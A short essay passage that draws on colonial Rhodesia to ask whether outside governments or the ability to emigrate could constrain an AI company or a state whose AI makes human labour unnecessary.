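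An outside government can help when it has little to lose by stepping in. The Colonial Office could refuse the Company a higher tax on Africans, but it was much less willing to confront an elected premier over the Land Apportionment Act. An AI company would still be subject to governments, at least while they could enforce their laws against it. Residents of a powerful state with its own AI could appeal only to other states, which might not want to quarrel with that state on their behalf.

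Leaving puts pressure on a ruler only if the ruler needs the people who leave. Rhodesian employers feared losing African workers to the Rand, but a ruler with machines to do the work might be glad to have fewer residents. Those residents would also need another country to take them, and Drago and Laine expect immigration to become harder once newcomers bring no economic benefit. Africans who left white farms could move to the reserves. When the reserves filled up, they could go back to working for wages, but only because employers still needed them.
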